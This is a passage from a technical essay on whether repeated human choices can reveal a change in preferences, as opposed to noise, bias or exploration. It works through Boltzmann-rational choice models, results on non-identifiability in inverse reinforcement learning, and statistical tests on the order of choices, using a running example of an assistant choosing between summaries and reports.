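# Telling Preference Change from Noise and Error in Human Behaviour

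## Inconsistent choices and the explanations that compete for them

Preference inference means working out what people value from what they choose. Economists use it to predict how people will respond to a new tax, and builders of AI systems use it to learn what a user wants. Many of the methods assume that preferences stay fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call that assumption unrealistic because people's preferences change over time. But people also choose inconsistently when their preferences have not changed. Someone who chose one thing last month and another today may have chosen something by accident, acted on a false belief or tried something out of curiosity.

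In a hypothetical case, an AI assistant helps a user prepare for meetings. Before each one, it offers a short summary (A) and a detailed report (B), and the user opens one of them. The user chooses the summary in nine of the first ten choices and three of the next ten.

One explanation is that the user has come to value detail more. The reward parameter θ is the set of numbers that measure how much a person values each feature of an outcome, and θ_t is its value at time t. Preference drift is a gradual or sudden change in θ over time, and it may affect only some parts of θ. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a user who at first wants concise answers and later prefers detailed ones, but who cares about factual accuracy just as much as before.

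Another explanation is noise, meaning variation in choices that does not come from a change in the reward parameter. The user may misclick, or find the two formats nearly equal and pick on a whim. Steady noise is a poor but possible explanation of this record. If twelve summaries and eight reports fell in random order over twenty choices, nine or more of the summaries would land in the first ten about 1% of the time. Among a thousand users like that, about ten would have such a history from noise alone.

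Another possibility is that the noise has grown while θ has stayed constant. A user who has become tired or busy may pay less attention and open whichever file is nearest, but still prefer the summary when they stop to think.

Systematic bias is a regular departure from choosing what one values most. The user may have valued the report more all along but chosen the summary out of impatience until a run of deadlines ended. Or one faulty summary may have led the user to believe falsely that summaries are usually wrong. Random slips tend to cancel out over many choices, but a bias keeps shifting choices in the same direction, so an observer who collects more data becomes more confident of the wrong answer.

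Finally, the user may be exploring. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person who learns how rewarding each option is by trying it, while a robot observes the person's choices but not the rewards. Similarly, a user might open a few reports, discover how useful they are and stay with them. To an observer, this looks just like a change of taste, but the reports were worth as much to the user on the first day as on the twentieth.

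### The Boltzmann rule

To compare these explanations an observer needs a formula that links values to choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, identify Boltzmann rationality as the most common one in machine learning and AI alignment. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its value). With two options of value v_A and v_B, this becomes

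P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(v_A − v_B))).

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they pick the better option almost every time.

Suppose the user's θ puts a weight of 3.2 on brevity and 1.0 on detail, and the summary offers only brevity and the report only detail. Then v_A − v_B = 2.2. With β = 1, exp(−2.2) is about 0.11, and P(A) = 1/1.11 = 0.90, which matches nine summaries in ten. To match three in ten, β(v_A − v_B) has to be about −0.85. Drift can produce that if the weight on detail rises from 1.0 to 4.05. A fall in attention cannot, because lowering β towards zero only brings P(A) down to 0.5. But ten choices are too few to rule out inattention, since a user choosing by coin toss would take three or fewer summaries about 17% of the time. A careless user who always opens the file at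 the top of the screen could also choose the summary well below half the time, if the report is usually at the top.

Three lines of work lead to the rule. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is on offer. Pitis (2026) explains in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* how the exponential follows. Suppose the odds of A over B are some increasing function ψ of the difference in their values. With a third option C, the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C, so ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), and only exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd), satisfy that equation. With only two options, as Pitis points out, any increasing function of the difference would do, so for a user who only sees one summary and one report, the exact shape of the curve is an assumption.

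Economists derive the same formula from random utility, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their account, the person always takes the best option, but each option's value includes a momentary component that the person feels and the observer cannot see. If these components are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with scale σ (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the choice probabilities are Boltzmann with β = 1/σ. *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014) credits the result to Holman and Marley.

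Random utility models instead treat noise as real variation in what the user wants. If the user opened the report one day, they really did want it more that day. Such a shock differs from drift in how long it lasts. The usual models assume that shocks are independent from one choice to the next, which Rawat and Rust call restrictive and attribute to computational convenience. A shock that persisted for ten choices would be very hard to tell from a change in θ, so the modeller partly decides where noise ends and drift begins.

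The remaining route comes from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In maximum-entropy IRL, the analyst chooses the probability distribution over behaviour that has the highest entropy while matching certain averages in the data, and so assumes as little as possible beyond those averages. That distribution again has the Boltzmann form.

The Boltzmann rule is known to handle similar options poorly. *LESS is More* (2020) traces this to Luce's axiom, which concerns choices among discrete and different options. Suppose a user values a summary and a report equally and chooses each half the time. The assistant then starts offering two nearly identical summaries beside the report. The rule predicts that the user will choose a summary two times in three, but a real user would probably keep choosing one about half the time. An assistant that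 trusted the rule would conclude that summaries had lost value, by 0.69/β, even though only the set of options had changed.

### What the assistant observes and what it must infer

The assistant's problem has four parts:

- a reward parameter θ_t, which the assistant cannot observe;
- a rule for how θ_t moves, written T(θ_t | θ_{t−1});
- a rule for how choices follow from θ_t, written P(c_t | θ_t);
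- the choices c_1, …, c_n, which are all the assistant observes.

Bayes' rule joins them. The probability of a whole history of reward parameters, given the choices, is proportional to

P(θ_1) × P(c_1 | θ_1) × T(θ_2 | θ_1) × P(c_2 | θ_2) × … × T(θ_n | θ_{n−1}) × P(c_n | θ_n).

Neither rule comes from the data alone. If θ_t could jump anywhere between one choice and the next, drift would explain any record of choices. For example, if a user chose summaries on Monday, reports on Tuesday and summaries again on Wednesday, drift would explain this as two changes in preference. Analysts therefore restrict how θ_t can change. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists earlier work that lets rewards change in small random steps (a Gaussian random walk) or assumes the number of reward regimes is known in advance, and itself favours explanations with few switches.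 Holding preferences fixed is the extreme case, in which T assigns probability 1 to θ_t = θ_{t−1}.

The choice rule represents the planner, which is the process, including its errors, that turns a person's reward into behaviour. The Boltzmann rule with a constant β is one planner. Others include a planner whose β falls in the afternoon and one that overweights whatever is quickest. Analysts have to restrict the planner too, because even a preference for simpler explanations cannot separate a sensible account of a person's reward and planner from absurd ones that fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann showed this in 2018, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recount.

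Researchers often model how an assistant should act in this position as an assistance POMDP. A Markov decision process describes a decision-maker who moves between states by taking actions and collects rewards. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, part of the state is hidden. Here the hidden part is the person's θ. The person acts on θ, and the assistant is judged by the reward that θ assigns to the outcome, so it does best by keeping a set of probabilities over θ and updating them as it observes the person's actions. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, gave an early version in which the goal is hidden and the person may pursue it badly. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit Shah and colleagues with proving that, once the person's way of behaving is given, finding the best assistant amounts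 to solving such a POMDP. Both versions fix the goal or θ at the start of an episode, so even an assistant that reasons flawlessly within them must attribute any reversal during the episode to the planner or to changed circumstances rather than to drift.

Other models relax that restriction. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) allows θ to differ in every round of a repeated game, but the assistant also learns how much reward each round produced, as if the user rated every document. Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward MDPs include a rule for how θ_t changes. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) keeps the reward fixed and has the assistant hold joint beliefs about a person's rewards and biases.

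### Identifiability and shortage of data

One reason an assistant can fail to reach a diagnosis is that twenty choices provide little evidence. If someone picks the summary in nine of ten choices, the 95% confidence interval for P(A), the underlying probability of picking it, runs from about 0.56 to nearly 1. If they pick it in three of ten, the interval runs from 0.07 to 0.65. These intervals overlap, but more choices would narrow them. After a thousand choices at a steady 90%, the uncertainty would be about two percentage points either way.

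The other reason is that some parameters are not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data, given the stated assumptions, would not recover them. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, explain that if two settings of a model's parameters produce the same behaviour, no amount of that behaviour can separate them. The Boltzmann rule has this problem because β and v_A − v_B enter only as a product. A user with β = 1 and a value difference of 2.2 has the same choice probabilities as one with β = 2.2 and a difference of 1.

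This hardly matters to an assistant that only has to choose between sending a summary and sending a report, since both users prefer the summary, but it matters a great deal for detecting change. Suppose the long-run share of summaries falls from 90% to 75%. The product β(v_A − v_B) has halved, from 2.2 to 1.1. Either the user now cares half as much about the difference between the formats or the user chooses half as reliably, and even a million more choices of the same kind could not tell us which. If the share instead fell from 90% to 30%, the sign of v_A − v_B must have flipped, assuming the Boltzmann rule holds, β is zero or above and the same two documents are on offer. If the planner can also include impatience, false beliefs or exploration, the fall to 30% becomes ambiguous again.

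Inference is also harder when θ changes over time, because the user makes only one choice before each meeting and the assistant therefore has only one observation for each θ_t. It can pool neighbouring choices only by assuming that θ changed little between them, but how much θ changed is part of what it is trying to infer.

### Why the diagnosis matters

Noise and drift call for opposite treatment of old data. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation*, show this with the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements. After each observation the learner moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards what it has just observed, where

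α = (w + v) / (w + v + s).

Here w is the learner's existing uncertainty, v the variance of the drift from one step to the next, and s the variance of the noise. Suppose w = 1. With no drift and heavy noise (v = 0, s = 9), α is 0.1 and the learner barely changes its estimate. With heavy drift and little noise (v = 8, s = 1), α is 0.9 and the learner nearly discards its old estimate. Yet the variance of the learner's prediction errors, w + v + s, is 10 in both cases. A prediction error of a given size is therefore equally surprising for both learners, but only the second should revise its estimate much. The formula applies to numerical measurements, but drift and noise also have opposite effects when the learner observes choices between two documents.

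If the twenty choices reflect one steady preference plus noise, the assistant should average them all. The user chose the summary twelve times, so P(A) is 0.6 and the assistant should keep leading with the summary. If the user's preferences drifted, the early choices no longer reflect what the user wants, and the assistant should discount them. A sliding window that keeps only the last ten choices puts P(A) at 0.3. A more gradual method reduces the weight of every earlier choice by a fifth each time a new one arrives. It puts P(A) at about 0.36 if the summaries are spread evenly within each block of ten. With either method, the assistant should switch to the report. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy object that both methods discount old evidence indiscriminately. The window that drops the user's old taste for brevity also drops everything the assistant had learned from those choices about the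 user's preferences on accuracy, which had not changed.

Neither remedy suits the other explanations. If attention has fallen, the assistant should give recent choices less weight than old ones because they are less informative. If impatience or a false belief is influencing the choices, the assistant has to correct for it, which reweighting the choices by age will not do. A user who is still exploring does not yet know which format serves them better, so the assistant may help most by continuing to offer both.

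## Proofs that behaviour alone cannot decide

Even if the assistant knew exactly how likely the user was to open the summary before any meeting, in any circumstances, it could not work out from this alone whether the user's preferences had changed. Two mathematical results lead to this conclusion. One holds the reward fixed and varies the planner to account for whatever the person does, while the other holds the planner fixed and varies the reward.

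### Any reward can fit any behaviour

The result about planners comes from Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They ask what an observer can learn from a person's policy π, a rule for what the person does in every state. They treat the planner as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, and call a pair (p, R) compatible with π if p(R) = π. To set aside estimation problems, they assume that the observer already knows π and the environment perfectly.

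Theorem 1 of the paper has two halves. First, for every policy π and every reward R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. Second, for every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, some reward R satisfies p(R) = π. The first half is true because p can be the planner that returns π for every reward. The second is true by definition, because a policy that p can produce is one that p returns for some reward.

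In the example, this planner opens the summary nine times in ten whatever the user values, so it fits a user who loves summaries, one who hates them and one who does not care. Armstrong and Mindermann state the theorem for deterministic policies, but the same proof works for random ones because a planner can return probabilities instead of single actions.

They also build three "degenerate" pairs out of nothing but the policy:

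- an indifferent planner, which returns π for every reward, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else;
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that same reward.

These describe a person who wants nothing, a person who wants exactly what they do, and a person who always does what they want least. An assistant that believed the greedy pair would never help the user correct a mistake, because it would think the user makes none. An assistant that believed the anti-greedy pair would try to undo everything the user did.

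The loss from such an error can be measured as regret, which is how much less value a policy achieves under a reward R than the best policy for R. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved for corrupted reward signals. They show that, whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward.

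The half comes from pairing each reward with its negative. Suppose the summary is worth 1 and the report −1, or the other way round. Sending the wrong document loses 2, the maximum possible loss, and an assistant that always sends the summary risks losing that much. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average in both cases, half the maximum, and no other policy has a better worst case. Behaviour without further assumptions cannot rule out a loss this large, though an assistant would not necessarily do so badly with an ordinary user.

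### Why simplicity does not help

An obvious reply is that these pairs are silly and that a sensible observer would prefer a simpler or more natural explanation. In machine learning, favouring simple hypotheses is often a way around impossibility results of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a hypothesis's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

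By this measure, the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum. Applying p to R produces the policy π, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The degenerate pairs add only a few lines of code to that program.

Simplicity also cannot settle the sign of the reward. Any planner p has a counterpart −p that flips the sign of the reward it receives and then plans as p would. The pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R), and adding two minus signs barely lengthens a program. A sensible account of the user is therefore about as simple as one in which the user has the opposite preferences but plans as if they were reversed.

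Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that a sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They reason that a sensible pair has to include a lot of detail about human error, such as why an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for chocolate more than the price they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements about what counts as an error, and people disagree about those. When Slovic and Tversky asked people about a well-known puzzle over risky choices, different people thought different answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The conjecture seems plausible, but the case against simplicity does not depend on it, because the problem with the sign remains even if the conjecture is false.

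One weakness of the argument is that program length depends on the programming language. The shortest programs for the same pair in two languages differ in length by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could invent a language in which "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair takes many pages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions described above, such as turning a policy into a degenerate pair or negating a pair, add little to the length. There is no agreed general definition of a reasonable language. Still, a programmer who chose a language because it favoured sensible accounts of people would be using that choice to supply the missing assumption.

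Other measures of simplicity do not work much better. Penalising slow programs does not rule out the indifferent planner, because it takes no longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a hybrid that uses the indifferent planner in half the states and the greedy one in the rest.

### Any changing behaviour can fit a changing reward

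*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) assumes that the observer knows the planner. The agent is entropy-regularised, meaning it maximises its reward plus a bonus, scaled by λ, for keeping its choices random. It follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/λ, except that the rule applies to the total value of an action, including whatever the action leads to later.

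Their result covers policies that change over time. It is easiest to read with λ = 1 and no reward after the final step T, which is how *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* restates it. Take any time-varying policy π_t that gives every action a probability above zero, and any function ν_t(s) of time and state with ν_T = 0. The policy is then optimal for the reward

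r_t(s,a) = log π_t(a|s) − γE[ν_{t+1}(s′)] + ν_t(s).

The term log π_t(a|s) gives more reward to actions that the person takes more often. The function ν_t(s) is the value of being in state s at time t, roughly how much the person can expect to gain from then on. The analyst cannot infer this function from the person's choices, and so may pick any function. The middle term is the expected value of the next state s′, multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts it because that part of an action's appeal comes from what happens later rather than from the immediate reward.

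We can check the formula by computing the policy it implies. The total value of an action, r_t(s,a) + γE[ν_{t+1}(s′)], equals log π_t(a|s) + ν_t(s). The Boltzmann rule exponentiates this value, giving π_t(a|s) × exp(ν_t(s)), and divides by the sum of these exponentials over all actions. The factor exp(ν_t(s)) is the same for every action, so it cancels, leaving π_t(a|s).

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward at each step consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1), because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one value of ν for each state. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, traces the equivalent result for a constant reward to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar (2002). The problem also affects agents that are not entropy-regularised. *Partial Identifiability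 and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how much ambiguity remains under each of the most common models of behaviour, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) does the same for models that include hyperbolic discounting, a form of impatience.

The formula becomes much simpler when a choice has no later consequences. If opening one document rather than the other does not affect the next meeting, the two terms with ν merge into a constant that is the same for both documents, and

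r_t(A) − r_t(B) = log(π_t(A) / π_t(B)).

This gives value differences of 2.2 when the user opens the summary 90% of the time and −0.85 when the user opens it 30% of the time. Once the observer fixes β at 1, the choice probabilities determine the value difference at every meeting, but not which document changed in value. The weight on detail may have risen from 1.0 to 4.05, or the weight on brevity may have fallen from 3.2 to 0.15.

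Econometricians set the free constant by assuming a value for the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. Kang's example is a model of bus maintenance that specifies the cost of replacing an engine. An analyst could similarly assume that the summary has zero value before every meeting, but then a user who had lost interest in summaries would appear to have become keener on reports.

Later consequences make the ambiguity worse. Suppose that reading the report leaves the user better informed at the next meeting, that being informed is worth 2 more than being uninformed, and that γ is 0.9. For a user who opens the summary 30% of the time, the immediate reward of the summary then exceeds that of the report by −0.85 + 1.8 = 0.95. This user likes the summary better in itself and reads the report for the sake of the next meeting. If being informed is worth nothing extra, the same choices come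 from a user who likes the report better in itself. So even with a known planner, the observer cannot always tell which document the user prefers for its own sake.

### Two exact explanations of one record

Neither paper applies its result to preference drift, but the two results together have a consequence for it. Suppose the user's true probability of opening the summary was 0.9 at each of the first ten meetings and 0.3 at each of the next ten.

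In one explanation, the user always values brevity at 3.2 and detail at 1.0, and only the planner changes. For ten meetings, the user follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. After that, they open whichever file is at the top of the screen, which is the report 70% of the time. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that such a planner exists for every fixed reward, because the state in their setup can include the whole history and therefore the date.

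In the other explanation, β stays at 1 and the value difference falls from 2.2 to −0.85 after the tenth meeting. Cao and colleagues' formula guarantees that such a changing reward exists for any record of changing probabilities, as long as every probability is above zero.

Both explanations give the actual sequence of twenty choices the same probability, about 1 in 11,600, and the probabilities would still be equal after a thousand more choices. Under Bayes' rule, the odds between drift and a changed planner therefore stay where they were before the observer saw any choices. An observer who comes to believe in drift must have got that belief from the assumed rule for how θ_t moves or for how people choose.

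Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar case in an appendix on manipulation. They imagine a person who behaves one way normally and another way after an AI system has interfered with them. The interference could range from a manipulative advertisement to coercive brain surgery. One compatible pair describes a rational person whose reward is different after the interference. Another describes a person whose reward stays the same but whose rationality has been overridden. They compare behaviour with and without interference rather than earlier and later behaviour, but the choice between explanations is the same. They make that choice by appealing to intuitions about which rewards are likely for a human being.

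A similar problem arises within a single meeting. Kang proves that a random utility model, in which tastes are passing, and a model with constant tastes and a planner that randomises produce exactly the same distribution of observed behaviour when their scales are matched, so behaviour cannot distinguish between them.

### Observing the person in more environments

The assistant could move the summary to the top of the screen to test whether the user habitually opens the top file. If the user kept opening the report, that would rule out the planner that always opens the top file. Enough experiments of this kind might seem able to eliminate every planner except the real one.

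*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why an observer may fail to recover a reward, only the second of which experiments can remove. Representational unidentifiability is mostly a matter of units, since adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying all of them by a positive number, changes no decisions. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two rewards lead to the same behaviour in one environment but would lead to different behaviour in another. For example, someone who walks to X by way of Y may or may not care about Y. If a new wall makes the route to X much longer and the person stops at Y instead, the observer learns that Y has some value to them.

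Amin and Singh's algorithm removes experimental unidentifiability by designing the environments. It has the agent choose between two outcomes at a time until it has found the agent's best and worst outcomes. For each remaining outcome, the agent then chooses between getting it for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and the algorithm adjusts the odds until the agent is close to indifferent. The number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of outcomes and ε is the permitted error. About 15 environments are enough for 16 outcomes and an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

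The method assumes an agent that always chooses optimally and has the same reward in every environment. Each answer halves the range of possible values, which makes the search fast, but if the user's tastes change partway through, the remaining range may no longer contain the right value. Cao and colleagues prove a comparable theorem, in which two sufficiently different environments or discount rates determine the reward up to a constant. Their theorem also requires a known planner and the same reward in both. Analysts can narrow the possibilities further by requiring the reward to stay constant over time or to switch as rarely as possible, but those requirements assume part of the answer to whether preferences changed.

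Armstrong and Mindermann describe irrationality as a further source of ambiguity, which observing more environments need not remove. A policy can cover what the person does in every environment, and the indifferent planner reproduces all of it. The ambiguity remains even if we require a planner to work in the same way everywhere, a requirement that could be used to exclude the indifferent planner as only a list of answers. If a planner p and reward R meet this requirement, so does the pair (−p, −R), which predicts the same action as (p, R) in every environment that anyone could build.

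### Where assumptions about the planner could come from

People nevertheless judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and often agree. If a friend loses a game of chess, most people conclude that the friend played badly, not that the friend wanted to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others want and how they go wrong, and that people cannot have learned these from observing behaviour alone. An AI system would also need such assumptions to infer preferences from behaviour.

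One option is to assume a limit on how badly the person chooses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes an upper bound ε on how much value each person loses through their errors, and keeps every reward under which their behaviour stays within that bound. Suppose the preferred document is always worth 1 more than the other. If the user always prefers the summary, they lose an average of 0.1 per choice in the first ten meetings and 0.7 in the next ten. If their preference switches after the first ten, the losses are 0.1 and 0.3. Only the switch fits if ε is 0.5, but both explanations fit if ε is 0.8. The method does not need a detailed model of human error, but someone has to choose ε, and in this example that choice determines whether a constant preference can be ruled out.

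Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose borrowing assumptions from resource rationality, the theory that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. Under these assumptions, a busy user could become careless, but someone who still preferred summaries would not open reports 70% of the time unless reports had become easier to open. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that related ideas will work in practice. They add that explaining biases as good solutions to ancestral problems would mean treating what evolution selected for as what people want.

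Another option is to look at how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win money and believe, from the cards, that her hand is better. Or she may want Bob to win and believe, from his confident behaviour, that his hand is better. The call is the same in both cases, but someone reading Alice's algorithm could see whether it uses the cards or Bob's behaviour. That works only if they know what the algorithm's variables stand for, which is much harder to work out for a human brain.

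The most direct way to learn about errors is to observe people whose goals are already known. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in simulation in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned optimally, while others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Every type also had a version with Boltzmann noise. The researchers trained a neural network to model the planner, then searched for the reward that, when fed through the network, best reproduced the observed behaviour. To score each inferred reward, they planned perfectly with it and measured what share of the maximum true reward that plan would collect.

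One version of the method trained the network on 7,000 examples with known rewards and scored 89.5% on average. Another had no known rewards. It started from a network that imitated an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the reward together, and scored about 86%. The same type of network scored 80% when the researchers trained it to assume Boltzmann behaviour and 67% when they trained it to assume optimal behaviour. So learning the biases was better than assuming the wrong ones. But the learned planners were imprecise. For people who planned optimally, they scored about 87% and 86%, while an exact model of the planner scored 98.1%.

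Shah and colleagues also ran the method without the near-optimal starting point. The average score fell to 2.6%, which means the inferred reward was nearly useless. Yet this version predicted 72% of an optimal planner's moves in new grids, compared with 64% for the version with the starting point. Accurate predictions therefore don't prove that an assistant has separated a person's preferences from their errors.

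Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, skip the planner and train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the network comes close to the maximum score for every type of simulated person. It also copes with robot arms that reach consistently for the wrong place, and does better with such systematic errors than with random ones. One would expect this, because the training examples include the true rewards, which reveal whether an arm is moving towards its goal or away from it and so remove the ambiguity of sign. A correctly modelled bias can even help with inferring rewards, according to *Human irrationality* (2021). In one of its examples, a rational agent avoids a dangerous hole whatever the rewards nearby are worth, while an optimist takes the risk and so reveals which reward is larger.

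Both sets of experiments used simulations, where the rewards were known. With real people, someone would have to decide what each person wanted in the training examples, which again requires normative assumptions.

Both methods also assume that the planner stays the same. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, which they call a strong assumption, and Schwarzer and colleagues need the same kind of behaviour in training and in use. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) relax this assumption by modelling a person whose choices improve with experience, but they must still assume something about how the improvement happens. If an assistant learned the user's planner during the first ten meetings and then held it fixed, it would attribute any later change in behaviour to a change in preferences,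 whatever the real cause.

To avoid this, the assistant would need to see choices whose goals it knows, from both before and after the tenth meeting. It might occasionally ask the user to find a figure that appears only in the report. If the user opened the right file equally reliably in both periods, but their ordinary choices moved from summaries to reports, that would be evidence of drift. This assumes the user chose files in the same way for these requests as for ordinary work.

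## What repeated choices can show when the noise is restricted

The proofs above place no restrictions on the planner. In practice, analysts rule out most planners before they look at the data, usually by restricting the noise. An analyst might assume that slips are equally common in every period, that slips are independent of one another, or only that noise never makes a person more likely to choose the worse option than the better one. Under assumptions like these, repeated choices can sometimes show that a preference has changed.

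### The scale of a preference

A fairly weak assumption is that one value of β applies to all the choices a person makes in a given month, though β may differ between months. Let f_A and f_B list the features of two options, so that θ·f_A is the value of A. Under the Boltzmann rule, the log-odds of A over B (the logarithm of P(A)/P(B)) are

β θ·(f_A − f_B).

As before, choices depend only on the product of β and the preference. Knox and colleagues usually leave β out of their models for this reason, and Kang fixes the scale of the noise at one. These conventions are harmless for predicting choices. But an analyst who sets β to 1 every month will mistake a month when the user was tired for one when the user cared less about everything.

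A second kind of choice, such as between plain and technical wording, removes some of the ambiguity. Suppose the user's log-odds in the first month are 2 for the summary over the report (88%) and 1 for plain over technical wording (73%). If they fall to 1 and 0.5 in the second month, either β has halved or every preference has become half as strong, and the two explanations fit equally well.

If the log-odds instead go from (2, 1) to (1, 2), a change in β alone cannot explain it, because that would multiply both numbers by the same factor and leave the first twice the second. The user's preferences about format and wording must have changed relative to each other, but the analyst cannot tell from the choices which one changed. If β stayed constant, the preference about format halved and the one about wording doubled. If β halved, the preference about format stayed the same and the one about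 wording quadrupled. To choose between these accounts, the analyst needs a third comparison in which the preference is known to be stable, such as accurate documents against careless ones. A fall in those log-odds would measure the fall in β.

This test needs a fair amount of data. With 20 choices of each kind per month, the gap between the two log-odds is only about 1.2 standard errors from zero in either month, and with 100 it is about 2.6. The test also fails if the user picks formats in a hurry and wording with care, because β could then fall for one kind of choice and rise for the other.

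### The order of the choices

Suppose that θ and β are constant, the same two documents are always on offer, and each choice is independent of the others. Any particular sequence of twelve summaries and eight reports then has probability P(A)¹² × (1 − P(A))⁸, whatever its order. This property, called exchangeability, allows an observer to test the assumptions without knowing θ, β or P(A).

The 1% figure for the running example comes from this property. If every ordering is equally likely, the first ten choices are like ten drawn at random from the twenty. Of the 184,756 ways to draw them, 1,826 contain nine or more of the twelve summaries. Including records that are equally lopsided in the other direction doubles the probability to 2%. The evidence is weaker still if the analyst looked at the record before deciding where to split it, because some of the 19 possible splits would look striking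 by chance.

A low probability counts against the assumptions as a group. The user's preferences may have changed, β may have changed, or one choice may have influenced the next. The observer can rule out a collapse in attention if the later share of summaries is low enough. Ten choices were too few for this, but with 100 choices, the probability of 30 or fewer summaries at β = 0 is only about 0.00004. Three summaries in ten choices are 2.3 times as probable at a true rate of 30% as under a coin toss, and 30 in 100 are about 3,700 times as probable.

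### Agreement between neighbouring choices

Comparing two halves of a record works well when a preference changes once, near the middle. A user whose preferences move back and forth could choose the same number of summaries in both halves, but choices made close together in time would still be more alike than choices made far apart.

Let p_t be the probability that the user picks the summary at meeting t, and assume that the choices are independent once these probabilities are given. Two choices k meetings apart then agree with probability

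m² + (1 − m)² + 2C_k,

where m is the average of p_t and C_k is the covariance between the probabilities k meetings apart. A user with a fixed P(A) of 0.6 has no covariance and agrees with themselves 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of the time, at any distance. Another user spends half their time at 0.9 and half at 0.3, and moves slowly between the two. Their overall share of summaries is also 0.6. But neighbouring choices agree 82% of the time in one condition and 58% in the other, or 70% on average. At long gaps the figure falls to 52%, because by then the first choice carries no information about the second.

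The following table gives the agreement for a drifting user who has a 5% chance of switching before each meeting, and for a user with fixed tastes and a habit. One time in three, the second user repeats their last choice without thinking, and otherwise they pick the summary with probability 0.6.

| User | 1 meeting apart | 2 apart | 10 apart | 50 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.6 | 52% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
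| Drifts between 0.9 and 0.3 | 68% | 67% | 58% | 52% |
| Fixed tastes with a habit | 68% | 57% | 52% | 52% |

An observer who compared only neighbouring choices could not tell drift from habit. Comparing choices further apart distinguishes them here, but only because this habit depends only on the previous meeting. A habit built up over many past choices would make the similarity between choices fade slowly as the gap grows, as drift does.

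Fluctuating attention is easier to exclude. If the user always prefers the summary and only β varies, p_t must stay between 0.5 and 1. With an average of 0.6, its variance can be at most (1 − 0.6)(0.6 − 0.5) = 0.04, so agreement can reach at most 52% + 8% = 60%. Changes in attention alone therefore can't explain agreement of 70%, provided the choices are otherwise independent. The bound is less useful for a user who picks the summary 75% of the time, because changes in attention alone could then raise agreement from 62.5% to as much as 75%.

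Twenty choices contain only 19 neighbouring pairs, so the difference between 52% and 70% is about one and a half standard errors. With 200 choices, it is about five standard errors.

### Separating drift from noise in a numerical record

If the assistant has numerical measurements, it can estimate how much of the variation comes from drift. Suppose the user rates each week how much detail they want. The rating y_t is their true preference x_t plus an independent error ε_t with variance r. The preference follows a random walk, which means that it moves each week by an independent step η_t with variance q. The change in the rating from one week to the next is then

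Δy_t = η_t + ε_t − ε_{t−1},

and it follows that

Var(Δy_t) = q + 2r,
Cov(Δy_t, Δy_{t+1}) = −r.

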